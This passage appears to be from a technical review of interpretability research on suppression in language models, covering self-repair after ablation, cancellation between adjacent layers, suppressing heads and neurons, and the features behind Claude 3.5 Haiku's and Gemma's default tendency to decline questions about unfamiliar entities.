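Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation called iterative inference, though they present it as speculative. On this view, the residual stream holds a current guess about the next token, and many layers update it in ways that tend to reduce its error. In the drink sentence, earlier components would write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so, and would probably also write a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablated that head, the first signal would remain and a later head would copy the name.

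A "done" signal from the name movers would explain why the backups can copy names but do little copying when the name movers are intact. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. Such a signal could also explain why the prediction of "Mary" has so little influence on the backups' attention, although no one has identified one in the perpendicular part of the name movers' output.

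Self-repressing heads offer more direct support for iterative inference, which predicts that a head will do less when its output is already present. Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the residual stream feeding that same head, then ran the model again. For head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, the direct effect fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. But the direct effects of other heads rose in the same test, and some heads showed a mixture of both. Adding several times a head's output may also create a residual stream that never occurs on real text.

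The hypothesis doesn't fit every part of the model. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, perhaps because they perform basic functions needed on nearly all text. Other computations take several steps in a fixed order, and repeating them all at every layer would be inefficient. Rushing and Nanda give the S-inhibition heads as an example, and accept that many heads may not work iteratively.

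Self-repair doesn't depend on correction between adjacent layers, though the two look related because both involve later layers adjusting the output of earlier ones. GPT-2 shows self-repair but not the consistent correction that Patrawala and colleagues found in five other model families.

### Artefacts of unnatural activations

Ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and training does not select for sensible behaviour there. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally. They changed their minds when they found that normalisation caused part of the repair, and they warn that other instances may also be side effects.

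This explanation is strongest for rescaling, especially under zero ablation, which can sharply change the length of the residual-stream vector. It is weaker for the backups, because their response doesn't depend on one peculiar replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* identified them about equally well (AUC 0.94 to 0.97) whether the replacement values were zeros, averages, values from other prompts, or random values with the same average and spread as real ones.

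The counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' study also respond when the core neurons stay within their natural range. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a neuron's value can be within its natural range and still be inconsistent with what else the model has computed from the prompt. For example, the model is still in an unusual state when it processes a true statement with a core neuron set as if the statement were false.

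Head 10.7 suppresses copied words on ordinary text, and the backup name movers sometimes copy names there without any ablation. So undamaged models already use the abilities behind these heads' share of self-repair, whatever the reason training produced the heads.

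## How widespread suppression is in ordinary computation

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so even a complete explanation of heads 10.7 and 11.10 wouldn't show how much of a model's ordinary computation is suppression. Researchers have published counts for whole layers, attention heads and neurons, but each count is based on a different definition of suppression and a different denominator.

### Layers that partly reverse the layer before

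The broadest evidence is the opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in five of seven families of open models. For each token, they took the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, which is its attention output plus its MLP output. If a is one layer's contribution and b is the next layer's, then

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

where a · b is the dot product and |a| is the length of a. They averaged this over about 100,000 tokens of text. The five families are Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, and the average of about −0.2 for adjacent layers includes values as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or wrote in similar directions. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model's layers.

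A similarity of −0.2 is a modest net reversal. If the two layers' contributions are equally long, the second cancels 20% of the first, and the component that cancels it accounts for only 4% (0.2 squared) of the second's squared length. At −0.4, the figures are 40% and 16%. The rest of the second contribution is perpendicular to the first.

Even so, chance would rarely produce similarities as low as −0.1. Random vectors in the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B have similarities with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The chance spread is wider for real contributions, because each layer's contributions vary mainly along 500 to 800 directions. Patrawala and colleagues therefore also compared adjacent layers on different tokens, which keeps each layer's usual directions but breaks the link between the two contributions. These similarities averaged close to zero, with a standard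 deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the average. The near-zero average also makes it unlikely that adjacent layers just write the same pair of opposing vectors on every token.

The individual values form two peaks, a large one near −0.2 and a small one near +0.1, with a dip around −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues counted any value below −0.1 as a correction. They had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 long responses and averaged the number of corrections for each distinct token. Most averages were roughly between 8 and 12, out of 31 pairs of adjacent layers. The averages ranged from 0 for the marker that opens every text to 16.66 for "202".

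They suggest that tokens get more corrections when their meaning depends on context. "Sustainability" averaged 7.63 corrections, while a line break averaged 12.41. In a separate test on long documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of context came with about one more correction. The comparison between tokens is weaker than it looks, though. "Jul" and "Today" both rank near the top, but each occurs exactly 100 times with a standard error of zero, so they almost certainly come from a fixed header that the chat format adds to every conversation. Their averages would then describe one context repeated 100 times. Many occurrences of "202" probably come from dates in the same header.

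The effect develops during pretraining, so it doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In OLMo 7B, it was absent at 5% of training, had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show correction between adjacent layers. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, so the two must be different phenomena. Attention heads carry out copy suppression, whereas MLP layers do most of the correcting between layers. Attention layers tend to write in similar directions to one another. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the two exceptions, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both include it, but they haven't tested this. Their reasoning is that a layer can't precisely cancel another's output if training keeps deleting random parts of both.

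### What the next layer removes

Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of one layer's contribution from zero to twice its ordinary value, and the next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. This resembles self-repair, although they warn that such a large change puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use.

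They also wanted to know whether the next layer weakens everything equally or targets particular directions. For this they used the layer's Jacobian J, a matrix that approximates how its output changes when its input changes slightly:

change in the next layer's contribution ≈ J · (change in its input)

Averaging J with its transpose gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a number λ. If the earlier layer adds some amount along one of these directions, the next layer adds about λ times that amount along it. For example, if the earlier layer adds 2.0 and λ = −1, the next layer adds −2.0 and cancels it. With λ = 0, the total stays at 2.0, and with λ = 0.5, it grows to 3.0.

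Patrawala and colleagues looked at the 50 directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly. The values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 where the next layer was correcting the earlier one, and around 0 where it was not. Correction therefore reverses some directions completely and strengthens others, so the average similarity of −0.2 can result from larger changes that partly offset each other. However, these 50 directions account for only about 15% of the variance in the earlier layer's contribution.

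Patrawala and colleagues call their interpretation "propose-and-reject". One layer writes several candidate features, and the next gathers more context through attention and removes the ones that don't fit. When the model reads "202" at the end of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would cancel the wrong ones. They made up this example and say they did not test the hypothesis. A test would have to identify what the cancelled directions represent and show that they did not fit the context.

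The correction may instead compensate for oversized outputs and have nothing to do with rejecting candidates. Attention and MLP layers usually read a normalised copy of the residual stream, which omits the length of the stream's vector. A layer then has no information about how large its output must be to make a difference, so it might write too much, and the next layer would trim the excess. Patrawala and colleagues found this explanation insufficient. Trimming alone should weaken everything the earlier layer wrote, and the effect persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which also normalise the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

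The next layer may also be doing other kinds of cleanup. About 3,000 of the 4,096 values of λ were negative, so it opposes its input along most directions, including many that the earlier layer hardly used. This fits Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that random vectors trigger more than half of the opposition in the models where cancellation is clearest. The most likely explanation is a combination of general damping and a more selective response.

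### Attention heads that implement suppressing relations

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* gives the most systematic count of suppressing heads, covering six models from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 70B. It tests each head's weights for 20 relations between tokens, such as a country and its capital, and for a suppressing version of each, in which the head lowers the related token. A head counts as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of the word pairs, the expected token is among those the head raises most, or lowers most for the suppressing version.

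Among heads that implement at least one relation of either kind, 20% to 36% implement a suppressing one, depending on the model. The share of all heads is smaller, since many heads implement no relation. In GPT-2 XL, only 250 of the 1,200 heads meet the threshold for any relation. The threshold separates trained heads from noise, since random matrices produced only five qualifying heads in GPT-2 XL and none in five other models.

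The paper also counts the heads for each relation. A few examples show how much the balance varies:

| Relation | Model | Heads that promote | Heads that suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | GPT-2 XL | 71 | 23 |
| Country to capital | GPT-2 XL | 60 | 19 |
| Verb to past tense | Phi-2 | 27 | 21 |
| Word to first letter | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 9 |
| Adjective to comparative | Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 13 |
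| Copying any token | Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 2 |

Promoting heads outnumber suppressing heads for most relations, but suppressing heads are not rare. They also do more than suppress copies, since most of these relations link two different words. Adding up a column could count the same head more than once, because one head can implement several relations.

This survey probably misses many suppressing heads. It covers only 20 relations and only effects on particular tokens, so it would not detect the S-inhibition heads' effect on where other heads attend. A second part of the study used GPT-4o to look for patterns in 2,224 heads without a fixed list of relations, and found a pattern in 62% of them. But GPT-4o saw only the tokens that each head promotes, so this part couldn't find suppression. On the other hand, the survey's 15% threshold is lenient, and a head that passes it may not follow the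 relation for most word pairs.

### Neurons that write against tokens

Some neurons in Meta's OPT models (2022) respond almost exclusively to one to five tokens, usually forms of a single word. In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis found 5,351 of these token detectors in the 66-billion-parameter model, all in the first half of its layers. More than 80% of token detectors lower the next-token scores of the tokens that trigger them. One neuron responds to "school" and its variants, raising the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowering the score of "school" itself.

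A model has reason to do this because the residual stream at each position starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons remove the current token's identity, which other researchers had assumed would just get buried under later additions. This is suppression in the sense used here, but it removes information about the input rather than opposing a competing answer. The evidence also concerns only the direction in which the neurons write, since Voita and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing the neurons.

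Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. They found another large family of neurons, in late layers, that each raise or lower the logits of a related set of tokens. The suppressing neurons typically come in later layers than the promoting ones. One suppressing neuron lowers the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. The paper also reports that 1% to 5% of neurons are universal, meaning that they respond to the same inputs across the separately trained models, but this is not an estimate of how many neurons suppress tokens.

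*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that suppression neurons are densest in the final layers of every model it examined, where they outnumber promoting neurons. It suggests that they could either sharpen a prediction, by lowering unlikely tokens, or flatten it, by lowering the most likely one. In some Pythia models, predictions become less certain in the last few layers. The number of suppression neurons in a layer is therefore not enough to predict whether that layer makes the model more or less confident.

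Most newer models use gated neurons, for which the sign of a weight is harder to interpret. Each gated neuron has two vectors for reading the stream, g and i, and one for writing to it, o. If x is the normalised stream, then

neuron's output = Swish(g · x) · (i · x) · o

The Swish function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If g · x is 2 and i · x is 3, the neuron writes about +5.3 times o. If i · x is −3 instead, it writes about −5.3 times o. The same neuron can therefore promote a token in one context and suppress it in another. Reversing the signs of both i and o doesn't change the neuron's output, so o pointing against a token is little evidence on its own that the neuron suppresses that token.

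In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compare what a neuron reads with what it writes. An enrichment neuron adds more of a direction it detects, and a depletion neuron removes it. In all 12 models they studied, enrichment neurons dominate the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, and more than 80% of those are enrichment neurons. GPT-2 has the opposite pattern, with depletion neurons mostly in earlier layers, so results from older models may not carry over to gated ones.

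A neuron's classification describes its typical behaviour, but the neuron can sometimes do the opposite. Gerstner and Schütze found that one depletion neuron in OLMo 7B, which typically removes the direction for "again", reinforced it when "again" was a plausible next word but only weakly present in the residual stream. This is possible because the Swish activation function is slightly negative for small negative inputs, which can reverse the sign of the neuron's output.

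These results seem to conflict with those of Patrawala and colleagues, who found the most correction between layers in the first two-thirds of the model, including the layers where enrichment neurons dominate. They can both be right because they measure different things. The neuron study compares the directions in a neuron's weights, regardless of which part of the stream supplies the input, while the layer study compares the outputs of two adjacent layers on real text. A layer could reinforce much of what has built up in the stream and still cancel part of what the previous layer just added, so it could look mostly reinforcing in one study and mostly corrective in the other.

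### Entropy neurons and copying from context

Some neurons reduce confidence without opposing any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues found a few neurons in GPT-2 that change the entropy of the prediction while hardly changing the ranking of the tokens. These entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This lengthens the vector entering the final normalisation, so every logit is divided by a larger number. For example, if three options have logits of 4, 2 and 0, halving them to 2, 1 and 0 lowers the first option's probability from 87% to 67%, but it remains the most likely.

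Stolfo and colleagues reported in 2024 that induction heads affect entropy neurons, which suggested that these neurons might restrain copying. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this idea in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", give the answer it had learned in training, or output something else. They replaced the activity of the entropy neurons with its average, and compared the result with doing the same to 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

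The overall effect was small, with between 0.1% and 1.0% of answers moving from one category to another. In three models, this change was larger than the change from at least 98% of the random sets. It was larger than only 91% of them in Mistral 7B and 92.5% in Pythia 1.4B.

The table gives the share of answers that turned into copies after each kind of ablation, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

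| Model | Learned answer became a copy | Other answer became a copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, and the second column supports this in every model except Mistral. They also say the neurons favour learned knowledge over the prompt, but the first column supports this only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral. In the other three models, removing entropy neurons turned fewer learned answers into copies than removing random neurons did.

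The size of the effect also depends heavily on the replacement value. In GPT-2, setting the neurons to their average activity changed the category of 0.3% of answers, but setting them to their most common activity changed 93.8%. A count of the answers these neurons control would mean little unless it specified the replacement value.

### Late features that lower the expected token

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used newer tools to trace how features interact in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found similar behaviour. When the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", several features promote "Austin", while another, which typically becomes active just before "Austin", lowers that word's logit. The paper describes a similar feature for "rabbit" in a rhyming poem, although that one also raises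 the word fragments "ra" and "bit".

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence. They are unsure of the exact role, and of why the features are so common and prominent only in late layers. Like copy suppression, the features lower the probability of a token that the model is about to produce. But "Austin" doesn't appear in the prompt about Dallas, so copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it can't explain that case.

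Lindsey and colleagues call late confidence-reducing features "so common" based on their impression from reading many examples, but give no count. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. These features could be just as common in the other three-quarters of prompts, or less common.

The share of negative links in attribution graphs, the maps of feature interactions that these studies produce, is hard to compare across studies because researchers prune the graphs before reading them and use different cut-offs. It would otherwise be the obvious measure of how widespread suppression is. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the links that account for 95% of the total effect on the output, while *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026)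 keeps 98%.

The share of negative links can depend a lot on how much of the graph we keep and whether we count links or weight them by strength. For example, in a graph with 60 positive links of strength 1.5 and 40 negative links of strength 0.25, 40% of the links are negative. If we keep the strongest links until they make up 98% of the total strength, 35% of those kept are negative. At 95%, the share is 25%. If we weight the links by strength, negative links make up only 10% of the full graph.

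Besides the problem of pruning, the graphs omit features held at zero, so they miss the most effective inhibition. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they leave out inhibition that works by moving attention away from a token.

### From counts to prevalence

Dividing each count by the total number of units of that kind gives very different answers to the question of how common suppression is.

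| Unit | Model | What counts as suppression | Share of all such units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of adjacent layers | Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity below −0.1 on a given token | 26% to 39% for most tokens |
| Attention heads | GPT-2 XL | At least one of 20 suppressing relations | 4% to 8% |
| Neurons | Llama 3.2 3B | Removing a direction that the neuron reads | Under 5% |
| Neurons | OPT-66B | Writing against the few tokens that trigger the neuron | About 0.2% |
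| Neurons in the last layer | Five models | Lowering confidence by rescaling | 0.07% to 0.2% |

Each row measures a different quantity. The first counts events on particular tokens, while the others count parts of the model, some of which may rarely be active. A small share of a model's parts can also have a large effect, as the two negative heads in GPT-2 Small do on the drink sentences.

Any looser definition would make suppression almost universal. Researchers often measure a component's effect on a logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, so a component can't raise some logits without lowering others. Even a vector in a random direction would lower the logits of roughly half the tokens. Finding that a component lowers some logit is therefore uninformative. A useful definition has to specify which token is suppressed, such as one that earlier layers were already predicting.

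How much suppression researchers find also depends on how they divide up the model. If one layer writes a vector and the next cancels a fifth of it, researchers see suppression when they measure the layers separately, but when they treat the two as a single block, they see only four-fifths of the vector being written. For the same reason, the erasing neurons that Rushing and Nanda found in Pythia 160M don't show up in their layer's total output.

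Suppression is a routine part of how these models compute. Researchers have found it in every model family covered here, and in five of them it occurs between adjacent layers on nearly every token of ordinary text. The published results aren't enough to put a percentage on how widespread it is, and much of what researchers counted as suppression may be general damping or the removal of information the model has already used.

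To estimate properly how common suppression is, researchers would have to define it in advance and sample both the text and the components at random, keeping the cases they can't interpret. For each sampled pair of components, they would change the output of the earlier one and measure how the later one responds. They would then repeat the test with random vectors of the same size, to separate a response to particular content from damping that would happen anyway. Because small effects vastly outnumber large ones, they should also report how strong the suppression is and how the estimate changes with the cut-off. They would need to repeat all of this in each model family, since GPT-2 and Llama 3 differ even in whether their layers correct each other.

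## The default "can't answer" circuit and the features that switch it off

Most of the inhibition described so far affects which word a model predicts next, but inhibition between features can also affect whether a model answers a question at all. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this model declines a question about someone it has no information on but answers the same question about a famous person. In their account, a tendency to decline is on by default in conversation, and features that respond to familiar people and topics switch it off.

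### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word. It apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable here, since most such sentences end with the name of a sport. Later training discourages guessing when the model writes as an assistant, so the researchers looked for a mechanism that prevents it.

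In an attribution graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sport activate other features that promote the name of a sport. A group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology instead and has a larger effect. These features are also active when the assistant questions a user's premise or writes that it lacks information. Unlike the late features that lower the logit of an expected word, they promote a different kind of response.

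Lindsey and colleagues describe the "can't answer" features as on by default because they receive positive input from features that are active in every kind of conversation. Features for unfamiliar names activate the "can't answer" features further. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general first-name feature activate the unfamiliar-name features, which may therefore also be on by default whenever a name appears.

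Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are all inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin. In the graph, features specific to Michael Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which have negative links to the "can't answer" features.

### Interventions in both directions

To test these links, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' activity while the model ran. When they activated the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the "can't answer" features weakened and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. The known-answer features therefore affect whether the model answers but don't supply the answer. When the researchers inhibited these features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

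Other results fit this account less well. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Haiku decline, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' ordinary activity on these prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The method also guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions. The researchers held features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so before that layer the effect of one feature on another has to match the direct effect in the graph. The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence, because the method doesn't force them to match the prediction.

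### A familiar name without a known answer

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher in their own group.

None of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were active for Batson. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly inhibiting these features made the "can't answer" features more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name seems to have been enough to switch off the default, even though the model had no reliable answer.

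The table uses invented numbers to show how one "can't answer" feature could behave in these cases. The feature is active only if its total input is above 1.0.

| Input to the "can't answer" feature | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation format | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Unfamiliar name | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known entity or answer | 0 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| Total | +3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
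| State | On | Off | Off |

The inhibition for Karpathy is half as strong as for Jordan, but it still keeps the "can't answer" feature below its threshold. Halving the inhibition again would raise the total to 1.25 and turn the feature on. Activating the unfamiliar-name features may have failed to make Haiku decline the Jordan question because an extra +1.0 would bring the total for Jordan only to zero.

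Errors about familiar subjects are common in other models too. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama is strongly associated with Chicago, so the model can produce this wrong answer by the same process it uses to correctly name Chicago as a city where he studied.

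Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual prompts, and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as dependent on associations with the subject. There were 1,406 of these errors and 7,381 others.

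The errors based on associations looked much like correct answers inside the model. This is partly because of how the researchers sorted them, but both also responded similarly when the researchers corrupted the representation of the subject's name, a test that played no part in the sorting. Existing methods for detecting false answers from a model's internal states had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors.

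Training the model to decline had a similar limit. It learned to decline 82% of the questions it had gotten wrong without relying on a strong association, but only 33% of those it had gotten wrong by relying on one. Errors based on associations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, so a signal that mainly tracks familiarity would be least useful for catching them. However, Cheang and colleagues didn't look for known-entity features, so we can't tell whether they switched off a default to decline in these cases, as they seem to have done for Karpathy.

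### Known- and unknown-entity features in Gemma and Llama

The Haiku study built on earlier research by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they searched for features that separate familiar from unfamiliar names. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. They discarded the rest.

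They then looked at which sparse autoencoder features were active on the last token of each name. For a feature that detects known entities,

separation score = share of known entities with the feature active − share of unknown entities with it active

A feature active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.70. For features that detect unknown entities, the score is the rate on unknown entities minus the rate on known ones. Ferrando and colleagues calculated the score for each of the four types of entity and chose the features whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out features that worked for only one type, such as films. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

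The best features were in the middle layers. The unknown-entity feature chosen in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". Unknown-entity features were also active more often than known-entity features on songs released after the models' training data ended.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat model, which was trained further to decline questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual stream. The model declined almost every one. When they prevented every component from writing in that direction, it declined far less often than usual.

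Adding the known-entity direction had a much weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to make up facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. Both directions had smaller effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern in Gemma 2 2B is nearly the reverse of the one in Haiku, where known-entity features could produce an answer but unfamiliar-name features weren't enough to prevent one.

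Ferrando and colleagues also found a different kind of inhibition in two attention heads of Gemma 2 2B, 18.5 and 20.3, which help retrieve facts by moving information from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduced this attention even for known entities, while adding the known-entity direction increased it. A signal that a name is unfamiliar may therefore make a fact harder to retrieve as well as making the model more likely to decline. The added direction acted through the heads' keys, because it was added at the position they read from, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small act through the name movers' queries.

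*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small replication in a forum post, shows why the choice of features matters. It took 4,697 features active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 8.7%, and to 12.5% when the features were twice as strong. At five times the strength, it fell to 1.6% and the top prediction became "course". These features probably include facts about Jordan, so the rise in "basketball" doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. Without the added features, Gemma's top prediction for Batkin was "golf", so there was also no default refusal to switch off.

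### Do these features matter at ordinary strength?

Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B matter at the values they have on ordinary text. They first reproduced the earlier result. Under strong steering with the unknown-entity feature, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%.

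They then set the feature to a value near the top of its ordinary range, only at the last token of the name. The model declined 1.5 percentage points more often, which could be chance. When they raised the feature at the same token to the value it reaches under strong steering, refusals increased by 12 points. Most of the published effect therefore depends on values outside the feature's ordinary range, and probably also on changing more tokens.

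Che and Li also matched each question about an unknown entity with one about a known entity, and swapped the feature's value between them. In the "installation" test, the question about the known entity receives the value from the unknown one, which should make the model decline more. In the "removal" test, the swap goes the other way and should make it decline less. They express each result as a share of the natural difference between the two sets of questions:

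share = change in refusal rate after the swap / natural difference in refusal rate

A third test, "rescue", makes a change earlier in the model that reduces refusals, then restores the original value at the later site and measures the share of the earlier change's effect that this reverses. Besides the two published features, Che and Li tested a known–unknown direction in each of two models. This direction is the difference between the model's average activations for known and unknown entities.

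| What they swapped | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |

Replacing the known-entity feature's value in a question about an unknown entity with its value from a question about a known one had an effect of 20%, the largest for either single feature. This is the closest test in Gemma of whether a familiarity feature switches off refusal. The effect was a net change of 8 responses out of 148, and none of the four single-feature results was clearly different from zero.

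Their tests can detect large effects at ordinary values. Swapping a set of 147 features for grammatical number in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model reproduced about 95% of the natural difference in its choice between singular and plural verbs. Neither entity feature alone accounts for much of Gemma's behaviour, though both may contribute together with others.

Che and Li note that self-repair might hide some of the effect of removal. The swaps may also understate the effect because they changed only one token. For comparison, setting a separate direction for refusing instructions to zero at one layer and token reduced refusals by 5 points, while removing it from every layer and token reduced them by 45.

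Nobody has published the same tests on Haiku, where they would be useful because the interventions were also much stronger than the features' ordinary activity. But Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features, so the weak results for single features in Gemma don't refute their account.

Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar entity-recognition feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81, which was not reliably different from the 0.89 of a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. According to Che and Li, Vicentino found that steering this feature didn't improve the model's calibration, and that ablating several features increased hallucination. This larger model can therefore also detect unfamiliar names, but a feature that detects them may be a poor way to control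 its behavior.

### Detecting an invented name and still answering

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 real entities and 50 invented ones (for example, the capital of "Norlandia"). From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier trained on the model's activations separated the two groups perfectly. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

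A classifier with access to 2,304 dimensions can easily separate 100 questions, perhaps by using superficial properties of the invented names. Galeone and colleagues argue against that explanation because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993. Even so, the classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that any later component uses it.

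They then compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that promotes refusal. They built both from the unembedding matrix by contrasting tokens that typically begin cautious or negative replies with tokens that begin confident ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A second detection direction, built from the difference in average activations, had a similarity of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding this second direction made the model decline less often, even though it detects invented entities.

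The angle alone is weak evidence. Two unrelated directions in a space this large usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero, and Galeone and colleagues found values near that level even for a behaviour they could steer easily. The similarity of 0.12 may also be partly due to their choice of tokens, since both lists of promoted tokens contain "I" and both lists of contrasting tokens contain "The". Their stronger evidence is that the refusal direction was a poor detector of invented entities, with an AUC of about 0.7.

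Steering can narrow the gap. Gemma declined only 13% of questions about plausible-sounding inventions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". Adding a direction rotated 15 degrees from the detection direction towards the refusal direction raised this to 60%. On obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%. Gemma mistakenly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues train the effect of knowledge-based steering into a model's weights, so that nobody has to intervene while the model is in use.

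A default circuit like Haiku's has to detect an unfamiliar name and also link that detection to whether the model answers or declines. In Gemma 2 2B, this link seems weak or unreliable.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this connection in ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its results seem to contradict the Haiku account. Across the models, support for answering builds up in earlier layers, while support for abstaining comes late and is often too weak to reverse it.

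They measured the choice just before the model writes its first token, using

margin = highest logit among tokens that begin an answer − highest logit among tokens that begin an abstention

A positive margin favours answering. The abstention set has 17 tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and the answer set contains the rest of the vocabulary. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

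To find the components behind the margin, they gave each attention head and MLP layer an adjustable gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with extra pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them. Components whose gates stayed open under pressure to close are "commitment-promoting", and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open are "abstention-promoting". Together they form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components (median 5.2%).

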